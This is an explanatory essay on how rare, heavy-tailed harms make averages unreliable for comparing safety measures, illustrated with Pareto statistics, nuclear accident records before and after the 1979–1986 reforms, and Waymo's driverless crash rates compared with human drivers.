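# Comparing safety interventions when outcomes are rare and heavy tailed

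## Why averages fail when harm is rare and extreme

A safety intervention is any step meant to prevent or limit harm, such as adding a second cooling pump to a reactor or a filter to a chatbot. People usually compare two interventions by running each for a while, adding up the harm and dividing by the amount of use. This works for harms that are common and roughly equal in size, like minor burns in a restaurant kitchen. It works badly for nuclear accidents or the worst outputs of a language model (an AI system that writes text in reply to text), because these events are rare and a single one may do more harm than all the others put together.

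People often confuse rarity with heavy tails. Rarity means that there are few events to count. A heavy tail means that the events differ so much in size that a handful of them dominate the total. A factory whose only possible accident is the loss of one particular machine faces rarity without a heavy tail, while a large insurer of houses may have thousands of claims a year and still face a heavy tail. The distinction matters because collecting data for longer solves the problem of rarity but may not help with a heavy tail.

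Severity is how much harm one event does. Exposure is the number of opportunities for failure over which events are counted, such as miles driven or conversations held. Large exposure is the reason to care about very small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that when people query a model billions of times a day, even its rare worst behaviour will occur.

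### Rare failures of equal size

In a hypothetical comparison, chatbot A does 1 unit of harm in 1 of every 100 conversations, while chatbot B does 2,000 units in 1 of every 100,000. Mean harm per conversation is 0.01 units for A and 0.02 for B, so B is twice as harmful.

Suppose a tester holds 1,000 conversations with each. A fails about ten times. B has a (1 − 1/100,000)^1000 ≈ 99% chance of not failing at all, in which case the tester concludes that B is safer. In the other 1% of tests, the tester overestimates B's harm. A single failure causes 2,000 units of harm, which averages to 2 units per conversation, a hundred times the true value. The estimates would be correct on average over many tests, but that is little help to a tester who can run only one.

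The usual guard against reading too much into a small sample is a confidence interval, a range produced by a procedure that, in repeated valid use, captures the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. The 95% describes the procedure, not the chance that a particular interval contains the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists mixing up the two among 25 common misreadings, and a systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, finds that the mistake is still widespread.

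For A, ten failures in 1,000 conversations give an interval of roughly 5 to 18 failures per 1,000. For B, no failures in 1,000 conversations give an upper 95% limit of about 3 per 1,000, which is 300 times B's true rate. At 2,000 units of harm per failure, that limit corresponds to 6 units per conversation, or 600 times A's mean. The absence of failures in the test is therefore no reason to prefer B. The test also provides no information about how much harm a failure of B causes, so a tester has to estimate that from other evidence.

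Statistical power is the chance, calculated before a study begins, that its test will detect a real effect of a given size. Suppose the claim being tested is that B never fails, so a single failure would refute it. A test of 1,000 conversations has 1% power. Reaching the 80% that researchers commonly plan for would take about 161,000 conversations. Even with 80% power each, two studies will both detect a real effect at most 64% of the time, as Greenland and colleagues calculate.

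Their paper also warns against comparing two measures by looking only at their separate intervals. The difference between the measures needs its own estimate and interval. For example, intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet a direct test of the difference gives P = 0.03, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur only 3% of the time if there were no real difference.

With enough conversations, we can rank A and B correctly. Over ten million conversations, B fails about 100 times, give or take 20, and does about 200,000 units of harm, compared with A's 100,000. This works because every failure of B does the same amount of harm, so its total harm is proportional to its number of failures.

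### When one event outweighs the rest

Counting incidents is not enough when some do more harm than others. The standard model of very unequal severities is the Pareto tail, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (θ/x)^α, where θ is the smallest loss and α is the tail exponent. Doubling x divides the chance by 2^α: by 8 when α = 3, by 2 when α = 1, and by only 1.4 when α = 1/2. A smaller α means a heavier tail. (*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* instead uses the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one.) In a normal distribution, or bell curve, the chance of large values falls far faster. Bouchaud and Potters, in *Theory of Financial Risk*, put the chance of a value ten standard deviations out at less than 2 in 10^23.

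If α is small enough, the mean and the variance are not finite. If the smallest loss is 1, we can sort losses into bands: 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. Losses in each band are twice as large as in the band before and 2^α times as rare. A band's contribution to the mean is size times probability, so each band contributes 2^(1−α) times as much as the one before. When α is above 1, the contributions shrink and add up to a finite mean, α/(α−1). When α is 1, every band adds the same 0.69 units, and when α is below 1, each band adds more than the one before. There are infinitely many bands, so the mean is infinite in both cases.

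The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Squared losses quadruple from one band to the next, so each band contributes 2^(2−α) times as much to the average squared loss as the band before it. When α is at most 2, these contributions never shrink, and the variance is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the general rule that the average of the nth power of the loss is infinite exactly when α is at most n.

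Losses can have an infinite mean even though every single loss is finite. As Chen and Wang stress, the sample average then grows without limit as data come in. The central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve, also fails because it needs a finite variance. Sums of these losses approach a different family of distributions, the stable laws.

Averages fail here because of the largest loss. The largest of N losses is typically about the size that one loss in N exceeds, which is N^(1/α) when θ = 1. For 10,000 losses, Bouchaud and Potters put it at about 450 when α = 3/2 and 100 million when α = 1/2. With an exponential tail of the same scale, it would be about 9. When α is below 1, the largest loss grows faster than the number of losses, so it is comparable to the sum of all of them. The largest loss is also of the order of 2^(1/α) times the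 second largest, or 4 times when α = 1/2.

When tails are milder, averages still converge, but slowly. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) calculates that a Pareto variable with α = 3, whose variance is finite, needs 543 observations for its average to be as stable as the average of 30 normal observations. At α ≈ 1.14, the value behind the popular rule that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects, it needs more than a billion extra observations. The evidence for a heavy tail can also depend on a single observation. In a plot of stock returns in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), removing the 1987 crash would leave data that might fit a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail than any Pareto.

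Tails this heavy occur in real losses. Chen and Wang collect estimates of α from other studies: 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber incidents. For banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud or failed systems, the estimates were below 1 in six of eight business lines, but significantly below 1 in only two.

Chen and Wang raise the objection that no real loss can have an infinite mean, because the world contains a finite amount of money. They reply that infinite-mean models often fit the observed losses better, and that imposing a bound can give varying or misleading answers. For example, with α = 1/2 and a smallest loss of 1, a ceiling of one million gives a mean of exactly 1,000, and a ceiling of one hundred million gives 10,000. The largest of a hundred losses is typically near 10,000, so the sample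 would usually look the same under either ceiling, and the mean would depend almost entirely on which ceiling the analyst chose.

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima and of values above a high threshold, describes the same heaviness with a shape parameter ξ, which equals 1/α for a Pareto tail. The theory is about a century old, but according to *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence* (de Carvalho and Richards, 2026), it has only now begun to connect meaningfully with AI research.

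### A measure that halves every loss

Suppose losses have a Pareto tail with α = 1/2, and a measure halves every loss without changing the number of events. An evaluator compares the total loss from n events without the measure with the total from n events with it. How often will the total be smaller with the measure?

For large n, the sum of n such losses, divided by n² and a constant, follows the Lévy distribution, the stable law for α = 1/2. Chen and Wang give its formula as 2 − 2Φ(1/√x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is also the distribution of 1/Z², where Z is a standard normal variable. The scaling is the same in both arms, so it cancels when they are compared. The untreated total then behaves like 1/Z₁² and the treated total like 1/(2Z₂²), so the treated total is smaller whenever (Z₁/Z₂)² is less than 2.

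The ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, another stable law, this one with α = 1. The ratio of the totals is therefore a squared Cauchy variable, up to the factor of one half. The Cauchy formula gives the chance that Z₁/Z₂ lies between −√2 and √2 as (2/π)·arctan(√2), or equivalently

1 − (2/π)·arctan(√0.5) ≈ 0.608.

The arm with the better intervention has the smaller total loss about 61% of the time. The number n does not appear in this result, so a thousand times as many events would leave it at 61%. With only one event in each arm, the chance is slightly higher, at 65%. The largest loss makes up most of each total, and collecting more events makes that loss bigger in both arms without making the ratio between the arms any steadier. If the losses had an exponential tail instead, 30 events per arm would put the totals in the right order more than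 99% of the time.

The estimated size of the effect is even less reliable. The true ratio of treated to untreated harm is 0.5, but in 95% of studies the observed ratio of totals falls between about 0.0008 and 324. The intervention would have to divide every loss by about 160 for the treated total to be lower than the untreated total in 95% of studies.

Comparing the logarithms of losses can detect a difference that comparing totals never could. The log of a Pareto loss has an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1/α, here 2, so its mean and variance are finite. Halving every loss subtracts ln 2, or 0.69, from every log. To detect that change with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the standard sample-size formula for two groups gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.69², or about 130 events per arm.

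However, average log loss tracks the typical event, and it stands in for total harm only if the measure shrinks large and small losses by the same proportion. Suppose measure C leaves losses with a smallest value of 1 and α = 2, while measure D leaves them with a smallest value of 0.5 and α = 1.1. D has the lower average log loss, since its typical loss (the geometric mean) is 1.24, compared with 1.65 for C. But D also has a heavier tail, which raises its mean loss to 5.5, compared with 2 for C.

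Health economists face this problem with medical costs, because a few patients cost a great deal. Mihaylova, Briggs and colleagues (2010), in *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs*, warn that comparing means on a transformed scale does not directly show how they compare on the original scale, and that policy makers want the mean cost. The analyst has to convert back, and the conversion depends on assumptions about the errors. The review recommends simple methods for large samples because sample means are then close to normally distributed. When α is 2 or below, a large sample does not guarantee this, and when α is 1 or below, the mean on the original scale does not exist.

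### What to compare

An evaluator can choose among at least five quantities, including the event rate and mean harm. The event rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, and it ignores severity. Mean harm is the event rate multiplied by the average severity, so it is the natural measure of total damage when it is finite.

A quantile is the value that a given share of cases does not exceed. For the two chatbots, the 99.9% quantile of harm per conversation is 1 unit for A and zero for B, because all of B's failures lie beyond that point. Expected shortfall, also called CVaR or TVaR, is the average severity within the worst given fraction of cases. In the worst 0.1% of conversations, it is 1 unit for A and 20 for B. To capture the tail risk that quantiles miss, the Basel Committee (2016) replaced value at risk, which is a quantile of losses, with expected shortfall in its market-risk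 rules for banks. *SHARP* (2026) found that language models with similar average risk scores differ sharply on the worst 5% of prompts, though a scale with a maximum score also caps the severity it can record.

One weakness of expected shortfall is that it rises steeply as the tail gets heavier. Bouchaud and Potters show that the average Pareto loss above a high threshold is α/(α−1) times the threshold. That factor is 2 when α = 2 and 11 when α = 1.1, and it grows without bound as α approaches 1. If the mean is infinite, expected shortfall is infinite at every level, while every quantile stays finite. Chen and Wang therefore recommend quantile-type measures for such losses.

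Unless a physical limit sets the worst loss on record, it depends as much on exposure as on the system. With a tail index of α = 1/2, doubling the number of events typically quadruples the worst loss, so comparing worst cases is fair only when the systems have had equal exposure.

Measures C and D show how far the five can disagree. Let C allow 12 events per million conversations and D only 4.

| Quantity | Measure C | Measure D | Lower harm |
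|---|---|---|---|
| Events per million conversations | 12 | 4 | D |
| Mean harm per million conversations | 24 | 22 | D |
| Median loss per event | 1.4 | 0.9 | D |
| 99% quantile of loss per event | 10 | 33 | C |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of events | 20 | about 360 | C |
| Typical largest loss in a billion conversations | about 110 | about 940 | C |

The disagreement arises because losses above any given size up to about 8 units are more frequent under C, while losses above any larger size are more frequent under D. If one measure produced fewer losses above every size, it would stochastically dominate the other, and anyone who prefers less loss to more would choose it. Chen and Wang point out that this reasoning works even when means are infinite. The measure that halves every loss is dominant in this sense, which is why it is a good measure even though the benefit is hardly visible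 in its totals. Neither C nor D dominates the other, so their ranking depends on whether the person choosing is more concerned about frequent small harms or occasional enormous ones.

No trial could check the closest comparison in the table, a mean harm of 24 against 22. D's α of 1.1 means a heavier tail than an α of 1.14, for which *How Much Data Do You Need?* gives a requirement of more than a billion extra observations. At 4 events per million conversations, collecting a billion events would take 250 trillion conversations.

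## Nuclear power before and after its safety reforms

The history of nuclear power may contain a real pair like the hypothetical measures C and D. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and in April 1986 one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded. The industry responded to both with reforms. After Three Mile Island, for example, plants got full-scale control-room simulators, new emergency instructions and their own risk models for finding weak points. If we treat the reforms as interventions, the accident record suggests they made accidents rarer but left a heavier tail. The costliest accident came in 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

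Engineers usually estimate accident risk with probabilistic safety analysis. They list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor and give each one a probability, so the estimate leaves out any sequence they fail to list. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2013) compared damage curves from older studies of this kind with 99 recorded accidents. The older studies had underestimated the frequency of accidents costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100. The alternative is to estimate risk from past accidents.

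### Putting a price on 174 accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, built a larger data set. They searched newspapers, press releases, regulatory filings and academic papers for sentences that paired a term such as "nuclear power" with a word such as "meltdown" or "leak". They counted any unintended event at a nuclear energy facility that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of property damage. Facilities included mines, fuel factories and transport as well as reactors. They found 174 events between 1946 and 2014.

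They measured severity in 2013 dollars, adding up destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. The official alternative is the seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale, but they could find scores for only 72 of the events. The scale's maximum is also too low. Fukushima is rated 7, but it would need a score between 10 and 11 to match the trend in damage.

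Small accidents often go unreported, so the main analysis uses only the hundred or so events that cost at least $20 million. Exposure is the number of reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

### Fewer accidents, with more unequal costs

Wheatley and colleagues assume that the yearly number of accidents follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. They model its average as the number of operating reactors times a rate per reactor, and assume that the logarithm of that rate follows a straight line over time. When they fit a single line to the years 1970 to 2014, the estimated rate falls by about 5% a year.

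Two separate lines, one up to Chernobyl and one after it, fit better than a single line. The Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models, is 159 for the two lines and 165 for the single one. The first line ends at about 9.8 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years and the second starts at about 4.1, a drop of 58%. Neither line's slope differs significantly from zero, so most of the fall comes at the break. Sornette and colleagues had estimated a fall of roughly 70% after Chernobyl using the older and smaller data set. Wheatley and colleagues recommend estimating the 2014 rate at 2 to 3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one a year among 388 reactors.

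The severity analysis puts the break at 1980, just after Three Mile Island. The median cost was $283 million for the 44 accidents before 1980 and $77 million for the 59 after. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gives P = 0.015 for the difference. The earlier costs have a roughly exponential tail, while the later ones fit a Pareto tail with α ≈ 0.55.

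The estimate of α comes from maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. For a Pareto tail this has a simple form:

α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u),

where n is the number of losses above a threshold u and the xᵢ are their sizes. If the tail really is Pareto, the answer should stay about the same whatever the threshold, and here it stays between 0.5 and 0.6 for thresholds from $20 million to $1 billion. The standard error with 59 accidents is about 0.55/√59, or 0.07. That puts α well below 1, so the fitted distribution has an infinite mean.

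The evidence for a lower median is stronger than that for a heavier tail. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is most sensitive in the middle of a distribution, so the P value mostly reflects the shift in ordinary accidents. Sornette and colleagues had also compared severities before Three Mile Island, between the two accidents and after Chernobyl. They found an exponent of about 0.7 overall and no significant difference between the three periods. Both data sets show that accidents became less frequent, but only the larger one shows a change in severity.

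### Dragon kings

A dragon king is an event too large even for the heavy tail that fits the smaller events. In *Dragon-kings*, Sornette and Ouillon (2012) review evidence for such events in many systems, though they call the field "very delicate and difficult" because data are scarce. A dragon king suggests a separate mechanism, such as a chain of failures that operators can no longer stop. Forecasts based on smaller accidents would then be too low.

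The evidence in the nuclear case comes mainly from radiation releases. Wheatley and colleagues use a magnitude scale on which each step means ten times as much radioactivity released, so if releases have a Pareto tail, magnitudes should have an exponential one. Of the 15 events above magnitude 3.5, 11 fit this pattern. The other four are Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. These lie between 7 and 8, and there are no events between 5.2 and 7.3. A model that adds a bell curve for this cluster fits better than an exponential alone (P = 0.04), and it gives each of the four at least a 94% chance of belonging to the cluster.

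A P value of 0.04 is weak support here because the analysts chose the model after seeing the cluster, and because the test's usual calibration fails when setting a component's weight to zero turns the richer model into the simpler one. For damage, the P values for the three costliest accidents since 1980 are around 0.1. The radiation cluster and the list of costliest accidents also differ. Three Mile Island is in the radiation cluster but cost only $2.8 billion in this data set, while the third costliest accident, at Tsuruga in Japan in 1995, has no recorded release.

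*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) considers both kinds of evidence together and concludes that the largest accidents are dragon kings. Wheatley and colleagues are more cautious about damage and keep a Pareto tail. They also try α = 0.4 above $1.1 billion, which is estimated from five accidents and has a standard error of 0.19.

### How much rests on Fukushima and Chernobyl

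When α is below 1, the total of many losses averages 1/(1 − α) times the largest. For any fraction f between 0 and 1, the number of other losses larger than f times the largest averages f^(−α) − 1. The other losses therefore add up to α/(1 − α) times the largest on average, and including the largest itself gives 1/(1 − α).

With α = 0.55, the total loss is on average 2.2 times the largest loss, however many accidents there are, so the largest loss makes up roughly 45% of the total. Fukushima, at $166 billion, made up nearly 60% of the damage in the 2015 data, which would correspond to α = 0.4.

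This makes before-and-after comparisons of total damage fragile. The table uses the 2015 prices. Wheatley and colleagues give about 13,900 reactor-years for 1980 to 2014, and the 2,000 for the earlier period is a rough assumption.

| Quantity | Before 1980 | 1980–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents of at least $20 million | 44 | 59 |
| Accidents of at least $1.3 billion | 11 | 4 |
| Accidents of at least $10 billion | 0 | 3 |
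| Damage per reactor-year, 15 costliest accidents | $17 million | $16 million |
| The same without Fukushima | $17 million | $3.6 million |
| The same without Fukushima or Chernobyl | $17 million | $1.3 million |

With every accident included, damage per reactor-year hardly changed. Without Fukushima, it fell by almost 80%.

Changing an accident's estimated cost can affect the comparison as much as removing the accident. According to *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016), by September 2016 the researchers had raised their cost estimates from $32 billion to $259 billion for Chernobyl and from $2.8 billion to $11 billion for Three Mile Island. With those two changes, damage per reactor-year rises by about half after 1980, from $21 million to $32 million. An article from the Russian party Yabloko puts Chernobyl's cost at $500 billion or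 more.

*Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) gives a third set of prices, which points the other way. It puts Three Mile Island at $110–225 billion and a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama at $32–54 billion. At these prices, the two accidents alone come to at least $70 million per reactor-year before 1980, compared with at most $55 million per reactor-year after 1980 for Chernobyl and Fukushima together. Most of the increase is the cost of retrofitting other plants. That is a real cost to society, but it does not belong in this comparison, because including it counts the cost of the reforms as part of the harm they were meant to prevent. Wheatley and colleagues note that the Three Mile Island retrofits could be left out because they were beneficial.

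The estimate of α is much steadier because it uses logarithms. It is 0.55 with all 59 accidents, about 0.59 without Fukushima, and 0.63 without Fukushima and Chernobyl. With all 59 included but Chernobyl's cost changed to $259 billion, it is 0.54. The conclusion that the later tail is very heavy therefore does not depend on one accident or one cost estimate.

However, the tail among accidents can become heavier without enormous accidents becoming more frequent. Three accidents costing at least $10 billion occurred in 13,900 reactor-years. At that rate, 2,000 reactor-years would produce 0.43 such accidents on average, with a 65% chance of none. The absence of such accidents before 1980 is therefore weak evidence that they were rarer then. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) overstates the case in saying that past reforms "apparently spawned the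 prevalence of dragon kings". The reforms may have prevented moderate accidents while doing little about the largest.

### Objections and later analyses

Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that the records are incomplete. They argue that large accidents are harder to miss, which is why they use the $20 million threshold, and that missing events make their risk estimates conservative. This supports their estimated level of risk well, but it supports their comparison over time less well. If reporting improved after 1979, more small accidents would enter the data and the median would fall even if safety had not changed. They suggest that better reporting and better safety both contributed. But better reporting cannot explain the low α, because extra small accidents would raise the estimate.

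Pricing the events is harder. The 2018 database has about 900 events, more than 90% of them with official sources, and its makers describe it as much better than the earlier one. They still aim only to get prices to the right order of magnitude, which they consider enough for aggregate statistics. That precision is enough for estimating a tail exponent, but the three sets of prices show that it is not enough for comparing totals.

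Another objection is that the researchers chose the change points after looking at the data. They describe an apparent change in damage around 1980 in a plot, then test for a change there. If there were no real change and an analyst tried five independent dates, the chance of at least one P value of 0.015 or less would be 1 − 0.985⁵, or about 7%. The Akaike comparison has a similar weakness because it includes no penalty for choosing the date of the break. However, both dates follow famous accidents, so the researchers had few plausible alternatives. They also compared severities in 1980–1989 with those in 1990–2014 and found no sign of a second change (P = 0.98).

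Some nuclear experts reject the whole approach because every reactor is different and the industry keeps learning. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same difficulty with people and firms but still find stable patterns in losses.

Estimates of the risk of extreme accidents are uncertain because so few have occurred. In 2015, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. By 2016, they had changed that period to 60 to 150 years. In *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (2016), they put the standard error of such estimates at about 50%.

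Later work supports the fall in frequency. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) gave each near miss a probability that it would have ended in core damage. From these probabilities, they estimated that the US core-damage rate fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island. They warn that the method may miss rare accidents beyond what a plant's designers planned for, and Fukushima was one of these.

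Evidence on the tail is more tentative. Pazsit and Avdic (2026), in *Search for Scaling Laws in Nuclear and Radiological Events*, analysed two databases and found that the severity of nuclear events "may follow a power law", another name for a Pareto tail. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, report a Pareto distribution for the severity of near misses, with a dragon-king regime at the top. They attribute 95% of the risk to factors outside the plant, and calculate that designs addressing those factors could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one every 300 years across the world's reactors.

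### Why no test of the mean can settle it

Even with better records, a test of a mean cannot be both valid and useful unless we assume something that limits the tail. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved this in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*.

Suppose accidents after the reforms cost $1 billion on average. Now change the distribution slightly, so that each accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing $10 trillion instead. The mean doubles to about $2 billion, but a sample of 59 accidents has a 99.4% chance of containing no $10 trillion accident. In that case, nothing in the sample would show which distribution it came from.

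If a test finds that the mean is below $1.5 billion in 80% of samples from the first distribution, it must find the same in at least 79.5% of samples from the second, where that result is wrong. A test with an error rate of 5% on the second distribution can therefore be right about the first only about 5% of the time. Making the added accident rarer and larger brings this limit as close to 5% as we like, so the test can do almost no better than ignoring the data and giving this result at random 5% of the time.

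The theorem covers any family of distributions with three properties: every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. It holds for every sample size, so no fixed amount of data is enough for every distribution in the family, even though more data will eventually give the right answer for any one of them.

Because losses cannot be negative, large observed losses can show that the mean is at least a certain size. But without further restrictions, no finite sample gives a useful upper confidence bound on the mean of a non-negative quantity (Chen 2023, *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*). The accident record alone therefore cannot show whether the reforms reduced or increased the average loss, since showing a reduction requires an upper bound on the mean after the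 reforms and showing an increase requires one on the mean before them.

### Three ways round the theorem

One option is to cap the loss at a physical maximum. Valid tests then exist, but the answer depends on the cap. With α = 0.55 and a cap equal to Fukushima's damage, the formula in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* gives a mean of $1.4 billion per accident. A cap ten times as high gives $4.0 billion, and one a hundred times as high gives $11 billion. With the heavier dragon-king tail, the three figures are $1.5 billion, $5.4 billion and $20 billion. (The paper's table has the labels of these two sets the wrong way round.)

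Wheatley and colleagues see no sign in the data that losses have reached a maximum. They suggest that making a city such as New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars, more than even the middle cap.

Even when losses have a known cap, the confidence interval for their mean may be very wide. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid interval for the mean of any bounded quantity. With 59 accidents and a cap of $166 billion, its 95% interval extends $29 billion either side of the sample mean. Narrowing that to $1 billion would take about 51,000 accidents, or roughly 51,000 years at the current rate. Methods that also use the observed variance can give narrower intervals, but they still have to allow for rare losses near the cap.

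The choice of comparison can also affect how alarming a capped mean sounds. The 2015 paper compares an expected loss of about $1.5 billion a year with the cost of building a large nuclear plant. The 2018 near-miss paper assumes one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, at an average cost of $100 billion, and concludes that accidents add only about 0.1 cents to the social cost of a kilowatt-hour. For 388 reactors, those assumptions imply an expected loss of $3.9 billion a year, more than the figure the 2015 paper presented as dire.

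Analysts can also compare quantiles, such as the median cost, which fell from $283 million to $77 million. That fall would be the same if Fukushima had cost ten times as much, which makes the median robust to a single extreme accident but a weak measure of catastrophe.

Estimating higher quantiles takes more data. The largest of 59 accidents has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95% chance of exceeding the true 95% quantile, so the later record is barely large enough to put an upper limit on that quantile without a model. That limit is Fukushima's $166 billion. Estimating quantiles above 95% requires a model. In the 2015 paper, the 99% quantile of yearly damage ranges from $54 billion to $332 billion, depending on the accident rate and the tail.

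The remaining option is to compare rate and severity separately. Accidents costing at least $1.3 billion fell from 11 in about 2,000 reactor-years to 4 in 13,900. Five of the earlier accidents date from the 1950s, when some of the sites were military or experimental. Without those five, the earlier rate is still about ten times the later one. If the two rates were equal, the remaining accidents would split at least this unevenly only about once in 2,000 times. This comparison requires no assumption about how large an accident can get, but the cost estimates must be roughly right near the threshold.

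This approach does not produce a single figure for total harm. An insurer that covers only the first $1 billion of each accident can conclude that its expected payments per reactor-year fell, but a government that pays for everything above that limit cannot conclude the same about its own payments. Most of the government's cost comes from a few accidents whose frequency and maximum size remain uncertain.

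## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

A car crash seldom kills more than a few people, so analysts can count crashes without worrying that the next one will outweigh all the others, as a single nuclear accident can. But deaths are rare, with American drivers covering roughly 80 million miles for each one. Driverless cars have to cover a good deal more than that before we can learn much from their record on deaths.

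The largest public comparison of an AI system with people on a rare harm comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its safety hub reports 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The hub gives percentages and differences, and readers can calculate the counts from these. For example, it reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. Those figures imply that Waymo's cars had 3 such crashes and human drivers would have had 58.

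The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks, and a 2025 follow-up extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. The main independent check is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same areas from 2021 to 2024.

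In the table, the rows for 50 million miles come from the IIHS study, and the other rows come from the hub. The rate ratio is Waymo's crash rate divided by the human crash rate.

| Outcome | Miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash worth reporting to police | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Any reported injury | 271 million | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
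| Airbag deployment | 271 million | 80 | 437 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
| Serious injury or death | 271 million | 3 | 58 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |
| Death | 50 million | 0 | 1.1 | 0 (0–3.3) |

The intervals are wider for more severe outcomes. The upper end is 1.3 times the lower end for any injury and 14 times the lower end for serious injury. The serious-injury result is still convincing because the reduction is so large. The result for deaths is compatible with a rate anywhere from zero to three times the human rate.

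### Exact intervals for small counts

An exact Poisson interval suits small counts better than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors", which works badly for a count of 3 and fails for a count of 0, where it gives an interval of no width. The exact interval contains the average counts that are compatible with the observed count. Its upper limit is the average that would give a 2.5% chance of a count as low as the observed one or lower, and its lower limit is the average that would give a 2.5% chance of a count as high or higher. For 3 crashes, the limits are 0.62 and 8.8. Dividing them by the 58 expected crashes gives the interval in the table.

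This treats the human rate as known. When both rates are uncertain, Waymo's analysts use a method that Nelson published in 1970. The data are x crashes by driverless cars and y by human drivers. If the two rates are equal, the chance that any one of the x + y crashes is a driverless one equals the driverless share of the miles. If the driverless rate is r times the human rate, that chance changes in a known way, so an exact binomial interval for the chance can be converted into an interval for r.

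In practice, the human benchmark adds almost nothing to the uncertainty. In Waymo's example, which uses an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, expanding the benchmark beyond 100 million miles hardly changes the interval. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had and how different the two rates are, so the common complaint that Waymo has driven far fewer miles than the public is irrelevant.

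The count of 3 also depends on how quickly police reports arrive. The hub includes a serious crash only when a police report confirms the injury, and marks it "unknown" if no report arrives in time. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and its driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If three such cases were missing from the count, including them would raise it to 6 and lower the reduction from 95% to 90%, with an interval of 77% to 96%.

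### The rule of three

When no failure has occurred, the upper limit has a simple form. Suppose each of n independent exposures has the same chance p of failure. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the true chance were above 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. This bound is one-sided, but the interval in the table is two-sided and leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is 3.7/n.

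The hub's results by city show why the bound is useful. Los Angeles and Atlanta both appear with a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes, since neither had any. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles give an upper bound of 0.045 per million, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles give a bound of 0.35 per million, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record cannot rule out that Waymo is worse than human drivers there. (How far such a null result should shift belief between two particular rates is a matter for likelihood ratios.)

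The 50 million driverless miles in the IIHS study give an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles. The human drivers in that study were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

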